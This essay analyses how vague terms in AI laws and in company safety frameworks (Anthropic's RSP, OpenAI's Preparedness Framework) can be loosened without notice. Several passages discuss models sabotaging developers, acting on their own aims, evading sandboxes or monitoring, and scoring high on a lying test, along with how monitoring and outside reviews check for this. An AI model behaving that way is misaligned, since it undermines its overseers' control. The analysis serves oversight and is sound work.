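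She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and brought the Act close to California's law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that they also replaced a test based on the cost of computing with one based on revenue, and lowered the penalties. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers' main duty is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks.

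The most important difference from California is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the office can write rules under the Act. The office could spell out what a framework must contain, which would make the duty more specific than a ban on unreasonable risk or a promise the company drafts itself. Anyone could compare successive published rules. But if the office settled such matters in private conversations with the companies, its view of an adequate framework could change without a public record.

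The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced the amended version yet. Like the other state laws, it faces federal pressure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of December 11, 2025, directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", another phrase with no stated way to measure it.

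### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's AI Act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), borrowed most directly from negligence law. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It combined this standard with something closer to a rule. A developer that took certain listed steps, such as giving its customers specified information about the system, would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could still try to prove that the steps weren't enough.

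Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but complained that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent" and urged legislators to reconsider this before it took effect, according to an article on JD Supra. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes failed attempts to amend it in 2025. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the starting date moved from February to June 30, 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The original Act never took effect, so no Colorado court decided what reasonable care required of an AI developer.

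Davis Polk notes that the new law omits the duty of reasonable care, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The word "reasonable" now has a much smaller role. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), someone who loses a job, a lease or another important opportunity in a decision that software materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act sets no minimum time for this review, but it requires a trained person with authority to override the decision to consider the relevant available evidence, have enough information to understand the software's output, and not "default to the system output".

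Most of this would probably not affect the hypothetical insurance company, because the Act treats insurers covered by Colorado's separate statute on insurance algorithms as already compliant in their insurance business.

In draft rules of August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) listed seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable:

- the type of review needed;
- the size of the harm;
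- whether the harm is reversible;
- how much a look at the evidence would add;
- the company's size and capacity;
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

Several of these factors resemble the terms of Hand's formula, but they don't all shift in the same direction as a company grows. A larger company has more capacity, which favours review. Yet if requests rise tenfold and the company still has ten qualified reviewers, it can argue that reviewers have become unavailable, even though it chose not to train more. The draft makes this argument harder by putting the burden of proof on the company and requiring "specific evidence". It also presumes that review is reasonable when a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need. One example is a tenant who loses a lease because the software had no record that an investigation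 had cleared them of rental violations.

Another example in the draft seems more generous to companies than the statute is. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer can check that the software worked as intended, see that the customer's credit score was too low, and stop without substantively reviewing the underlying evidence. This seems to conflict with a definition that requires reviewers to consider relevant evidence. If the final rules keep the example, Colorado will have publicly set a low minimum for some reviews.

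The draft also uses industry custom. Companies must verify a person's identity by a "commercially reasonable" method before handing over personal data, and a method that meets prevailing industry standards "likely satisfies" this duty. If most similar businesses moved to a weaker method, that method would seem to satisfy the duty too, even though the rule had not changed. But the word "likely" leaves room to argue, as Hand did, that the whole industry is behind.

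The record-keeping provision is probably the most useful for finding out whether reviews have become more cursory. Companies would have to keep each reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available, a written justification and the timestamps of the review. Investigators could then compare how much time reviewers spent in different years, evidence of a kind that is missing for American targeting decisions.

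The attorney general may not have the staff to look at many files. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the new law in its first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. People can't sue under the Act, and if a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can bring a case.

The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on October 6 and promised in the cover letter to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the letter neither defined those violations nor bound the office later. He asked that the duties start at least twelve months after the final rules are published, or that the enforcement policy become part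 of the rules. His objection is relevant to consumers as well as businesses, because an office that can relax its enforcement by letter can also tighten or relax it later without saying so. Companies would then adjust to the cases the office brings more than to the rule's wording.

As of November 20, Colorado's law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

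### Who decides, and who would notice

| Law | Who decides what it requires | Status in early December 2026 | Would a changed reading be visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Courts, after someone has suffered harm | In force | Yes, if a court publishes a ruling, but not if the parties settle privately |
| California's SB 53 | The company writes its framework; the attorney general can take it to court for breaking it | In force | New framework text, yes; a new reading of the old text, probably not |
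| New York's RAISE Act | The company writes its framework, under any rules from the new state office | Starts January 1, 2027 | New rules, yes; informal understandings between the office and a company, probably not |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | The company first, then the attorney general, then a court if there is a case | Starts January 1, 2027 | New rules, yes; a change in which violations the state pursues, only partly |

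Each January from 2028, Colorado's attorney general must publicly report how many cases the office has brought and how many chances to fix violations it has offered. But that requirement expires at the start of 2030, which leaves time for two reports. A drop in these counts could show that enforcement had slowed, but not whether companies had improved or the office had become more tolerant.

Negligence law still applies. Colorado's Act preserves existing rights, including those under product liability law, and complying with it is no defence to breaking other laws. Someone injured by an AI system may still ask a court whether its developer took reasonable care. The court would then have to decide how much care is reasonable, which the three legislatures did not specify, and it might treat the developer's published framework as evidence of what the developer knew about the risks.

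### The case for leaving it flexible

*The T. J. Hooper* is a good argument for flexible standards. A 1910 statute listing the equipment a tug must carry would not have included a radio receiver, so owners could have complied with it and still lost their barges for lack of one. Reasonable care required a radio once radios were cheap and useful, without a new law. The same flexibility could help with a problem that the California committee's analysis takes from the *International AI Safety Report*. Measures based on weak early evidence may be useless, but by the time better evidence arrives, it may be too late to reduce the risk. A duty of reasonable care can start with modest precautions and require more as evidence of danger accumulates.

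Hochul and the Chamber can fairly reply that a company has to decide what to build before any court tells it what was reasonable. That uncertainty burdens careful companies as well as careless ones. It is worst where the stakes are highest, because courts worked out what reasonable care means by deciding a great many cases about wrecks and injuries, and nobody wants a long series of AI catastrophes to learn from.

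Flexible standards probably suit routine decisions better than catastrophic risks. Refused loans and job applications are common enough to produce many disputes, and rulings on them could give companies guidance within a few years. Colorado has made such rulings less likely by reserving enforcement for the attorney general. For catastrophic risks, a legislature could combine a general duty with a list of minimum precautions, much as Colorado's 2024 Act combined reasonable care with listed steps. Companies would know where to start, and a court could still find that following the list was not enough.

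## Sufficient safeguards in AI companies' safety policies

The safety frameworks that California and New York now require began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

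Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and keeps a public log of the changes, so outsiders can compare the wording over three years. It made nearly every change by open amendment, but the amendments also replaced fixed procedures with somebody's judgment about what is good enough. That judgment could become more lenient without an entry in the log.

### How a framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model that reaches this threshold needs certain safeguards, including classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. It also needs security measures to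 stop anyone from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the classifiers. Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described the second and third in some detail. It left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood the models that would need them.

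At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer is also responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Like the manager of the insurance company's review desk, both work for an employer that wants to sell a product that a strict reading could delay. However, after they approve a risk report, they must share it with the board and with a separate trust that helps oversee the company, and at least 200 employees can read it without redactions.

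### Adequate, acceptable, strong

The table shows how Anthropic has worded its central promise about safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the version 1.0 passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The 2025 sentence is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

| Version | Date | What Anthropic promised |
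|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it can't keep up with the safety procedures for their level |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without "adequate safeguards" |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels" |
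| 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | To recommend that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely |

"Adequate", "acceptable" and "strong" are about equally vague. Anthropic's bigger change in October 2024 was to the detailed requirements behind the promise. Version 1.0 required staff to test models every three months, use 1% of compute to draw out a model's full abilities, and keep a sixfold margin of scaling between current models and the next threshold. Version 2.0 replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with general requirements, such as matching a real attacker's effort, and lengthened the interval between tests to six months' worth of improvements (or a set increase in computing power). It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make a case that its models were "sufficiently far" from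 each threshold.

Anthropic's reasons resembled Hart's argument against deciding future cases before knowing enough about them. It said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and that nobody knew enough to say exactly how wide the margin should be. These reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's testers tried as hard as an attacker would, whereas they can count the months between tests.

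### Which insiders count

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights. The previous version, issued six weeks earlier, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope, meaning very capable employees working for a government or under its pressure. The amended version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

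The company argued that such insiders add little to the dangers that ASL-3 is meant to address. With weapons, the worry is that large numbers of people will get access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards) is more likely to cause than a theft. With automated research, the worry is mostly that AI systems will sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic could have made them six weeks earlier, and it cited no new evidence in its changelog.

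Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has since described some confusion inside the company about what ASL-3 security meant. Some people believed it should stop even a skilled engineer with authorised access from taking the weights, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had never covered sophisticated insiders. The company publicly adopted the looser reading in the amendment, before the model came out.

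Mowshowitz may have this footnote in mind when he complains of "silently changing the RSP right before a release." The footnote was public, but critics had only eight days to find it and object. The looser reading may also have been in use, unannounced, before the footnote appeared. If the security team was already working to that reading in April 2025, which only people inside Anthropic would know, it was following an interpretation that the text of version 2.1 seems to rule out.

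### Goals in place of commitments

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the sentence about keeping risks below acceptable levels and split the old duties into two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

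Williams and Freund report that security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves used to be required and is now only recommended. Anthropic had also promised that when a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It has dropped that promise, and the nearest recommendation applies at a higher threshold.

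To compensate, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the roadmap's targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Some of them are easier to check than the commitments they replaced. One was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had said in advance what it would compare, which it never did for "acceptable levels". Unlike the old wording, though, the roadmap doesn't oblige Anthropic to hold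 back a model if it misses a goal.

Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but found that it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act because it was uncertain about the risk itself.

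A better or faster trial might show how much a model helps an amateur to make a weapon, but no trial can settle how much help counts as "significant". That is a borderline question of the kind Peirce described.

Anthropic's other reasons were that the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and that one company probably couldn't build the higher safeguards by itself. The research institute RAND has defined a top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, and called it "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

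The company also considered defining the fourth and fifth safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. The new definitions would have been public, so this wouldn't strictly have been silent reinterpretation. But the company would have kept its promise of adequate safeguards while requiring much less of itself, and casual readers would probably have missed the change.

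### The argument over the pause commitment

Karnofsky defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that the old commitments gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development. He has described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. This is unusually direct evidence that interpreters feel pressure to avoid a strict reading when it would hurt them. But with the consequence removed, an honest finding that risk is high may now lead only to a paragraph in a risk report.

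He also argues that nobody can choose good binding commitments years in advance in a field that changes this fast. A company that chooses badly puts its effort into the wrong safeguards, or follows the letter of a rule that its own staff consider unreasonable. He thinks an ambitious but achievable target focuses people's work better.

Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to admit the change than to break the promise quietly later, and he thanks Anthropic for announcing it in advance. He still calls the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the original commitment. The policy always let Anthropic revise it. But when outsiders doubted that it would ever force a pause, employees insisted that the conditions for pausing were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound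 the company like a sailor tied to a mast. On this account, people had come to believe the policy was more binding than its text, and Anthropic benefited from that belief.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the risk reports. But they had never thought a pause very likely. They also point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, and that the risk reports cover some unreleased models that the company uses internally. They prefer honesty about limits to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

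Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models nine months after dropping the commitment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes principles for AI legislation. Williams and Freund had argued in March that Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for regulation.

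The pause is some evidence against Mowshowitz's expectation that Anthropic would go ahead almost regardless of risk. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, and it is too early to say whether this pause qualifies. The pause covers only general release, whereas Anthropic's old promise covered training too. Because Anthropic paused by choice, it can start releasing models again without breaking or amending any commitment.

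### What happens if competitors do less

Every version of the policy has made allowances for competitors' actions, though on very different terms. The first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the broader version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the U.S. government to regulate.

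In version 3.0 the starting point changed, as Williams and Freund explain. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did less. It now begins with weaker promises about the future and adds to them in certain situations:

- If it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development if necessary for as long as it keeps a significant lead.
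- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost or less, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The promise to copy better safeguards resembles Learned Hand's ruling on the tugs, in which he judged the other companies by the standard of one careful company that had radios. The other two promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and the company admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether they apply. If its staff gradually came to expect more proof before calling evidence "clear" or "strong", these two promises would apply less and less often, even though their wording hadn't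 changed.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar language in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's called for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's required a corporate governance body to find a model's safety case "adequate" before general release. Both companies also left themselves some room to respond to rivals. Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI was more specific, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. That acknowledgement would at least leave a dated public record of the change.

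### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic has several times rewritten its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Such systems could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

| Version | When a model or company crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Lower threshold: AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Upper threshold: AI can dramatically accelerate the rate of scaling |
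| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI |

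The 2025 version was already hard to apply before Anthropic replaced it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It removed that threshold two weeks later.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. This is different from doubling each researcher's productivity, which might speed up progress much less.

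The July amendment made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI began to help was 10 units a year. Without AI, progress would now have slowed to 5, but AI tools keep it at 10. Version 3.1 would count this as doubling, because 10 is twice 5. Under version 3.4, the pace would also have to reach 20. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect that. This makes sense, though a company whose AI supplies half of its progress still depends heavily on AI for its research.

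Anthropic published all of these versions, but its descriptions of the changes didn't always match. It wrote on its updates page that neither of the main changes in version 3.1 significantly altered the substance. But it wrote in the policy's changelog that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". Someone who read only the updates page could have missed that the measure itself had changed.

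On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this finding on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

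Anthropic's policy leaves unclear whether the company must now get a full outside review. It requires one when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic crossed that threshold because of models it expects to build, so it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable. It could also take the stricter view that the review requirement now applies. The text allows both readings, so the officer who interprets the policy could choose either without amending it.

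### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Outside review began before the policy required it. METR, a research group that evaluates the abilities and dangers of AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on harmful aims of their own and contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, the general term for such aims, as "low".

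Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of the August rating. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

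A finding that safeguards are sufficient can stop being true as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of trying if it could, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tried. The risk of catastrophe is the product of these, 0.05%. If a later model has a 90% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 4.5%, which is ninety times as high.

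The policy partly allows for this. Under version 3.4, a developer's case against sabotage by its models may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but should draw more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the models' tendencies as the risk becomes harder to rule out. So the policy always allowed a developer to call the risk low because its models weren't capable enough. The standard would change silently if Anthropic kept the rating at "low" after that argument stopped working, based on evidence about safeguards that it would once have considered too weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", so the argument could stop working between one report and the next.

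METR's other reviews show how much a review depends on access. The October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut parts of it, but made no redactions. Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers catch up. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

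METR has challenged some of Anthropic's conclusions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. An outside reviewer who can publicly disagree about borderline cases makes it harder for a company to shift a threshold unnoticed.

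### Where practice moved first

The clearest departures from the policy's text date from its first year. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own record and disclosed a handful of shortfalls:

- It had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and blamed an ambiguous definition of the interval.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
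- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, so staff had relied on rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk, and the late tests are a trivial breach at most. The margin is more interesting because version 1.0 specified a number, staff used rough predictions instead, and version 2.0 then removed the number. Anthropic made the amendment openly, but only after its practice had changed. The autonomy tests also changed before the policy did. If version 1.0 required an amendment before anyone changed those tests, Anthropic was following a looser reading of its policy until it told the public in October 2024. That is the strongest candidate for silent reinterpretation in the policy's history, although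 Anthropic thought the new tests were better and disclosed them itself.

The February 2026 decision about Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was by then deciding mostly based on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. Showing that Anthropic had lowered the bar would require knowing how it would have judged the same evidence in March 2025, when it first defined the threshold, and it had published no worked example of a model that would just qualify. Anthropic did publish its doubts, and it prepared a sabotage risk report on the new model whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

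Some published changes are also easy to overlook. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each risk report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from people who had helped write the report. The changelog for version 3.1 lists a revision to how Anthropic uses internal feedback but omits the removal of the word "separate". The amendment counts as open because anyone could compare the two texts, though few people will do so.

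Courts may never interpret most of these words. Anthropic complies with laws such as SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California's attorney general would probably look there first for a broken promise. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer who reports on the Responsible Scaling Policy still mostly decide what "adequate" and "strong" mean in it.

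## Words that decide when a duty applies

Whether Anthropic needs a full outside review depends partly on whether a model is "highly capable". Words like "release", "deployment", "significant" and "substantially" also often decide whether a duty applies, so we can call them trigger words. They differ from words like "adequate" and "strong", which set how much a duty demands. A narrow reading of a trigger word can remove a duty even though its written requirements stay the same.

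Suppose the insurance company's policy required appropriate human review of every "significant" decision. If all 100,000 daily decisions are significant, the ten reviewers have about three seconds for each. If the manager counts only the largest 1% of claims as significant, they have nearly five minutes for each, and nobody reviews the rest. An auditor who asked to see the reviews would find that they were done carefully. Most claimants no longer get a review, even though the manager hasn't lowered the standard for an appropriate one.

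Drafters need trigger words, which decide when a duty applies, because repeating safety tests after every trivial change to a model would be impractical. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains several.

| Trigger words | What they start |
|---|---|
| A "significant change in the deployment conditions" of an existing model | A new assessment, if the old reports no longer fit |
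| A "substantial increase in the capability frontier" from an AI agent | An assessment, even if only OpenAI's staff use the agent |
| "Large-scale internal deployment" of a model with high cyber ability | Safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own |
| "Major deployments" | Publication of test results |

OpenAI gives examples of a significant change, such as releasing a model's weights, but doesn't say how to measure significance. If it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it.

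Even an exact number gives no protection if the duty doesn't apply. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own while writing code may be more dangerous than a chatbot.

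### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's best-known complaint is about OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the framework calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders and work on cyberdefence. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI deploys the model internally at large scale.

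On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three cyber tests, so the company couldn't rule it out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required some heavy users to verify their identity.

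All of these measures were aimed at outsiders. To watch for misalignment inside the company, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for about five months. The monitoring wasn't in real time, so it couldn't prevent harm, and OpenAI conceded that it wouldn't be enough for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. In a note, OpenAI explained why it thought the framework didn't require more. It had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous.

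The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

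### Two readings of one row

The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework, where one column describes the risk and the next lists the safeguards. The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the risk column, which describes a highly autonomous model that gets around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring and so undermines the company's control over every other risk.

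OpenAI can argue that the columns belong together. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that resembles misalignment involves an autonomous model. A model that can't work alone for long is also less likely to successfully sabotage the company, so it makes some sense to reserve the expensive safeguards for models that can.

The critics' reading fits the wording better. When OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, as with "large-scale internal deployment", it put the limit in the safeguards column, and it could have added autonomy there too. A second table, on abilities that OpenAI is still studying, also says that if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any main category, the potential response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. On OpenAI's reading, the sentence in the cybersecurity row adds little to this, though it isn't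 quite redundant because the second table lists only "potential" responses.

An appendix to the framework lists several claims that OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, including that the model can't act autonomously. This suggests that a lack of autonomy was meant to be something OpenAI could demonstrate once the duty applied. In February, OpenAI instead used it to conclude that the duty didn't apply.

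The choice of reading affects who has to prove what. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI needed evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act alone for long, or another safeguard that met the standard. Under its own reading, OpenAI could go ahead because it had seen no evidence of such autonomy. It also admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, which it had named as an ability to study ten months earlier.

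The evidence in OpenAI's system card is mixed. In simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A U.S. government testing centre found that it was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it failed the scenario that required it to evade monitoring software, and it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as enough autonomy to carry out something like a severe cyberattack, and the model may well not have met that definition.

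Still, OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

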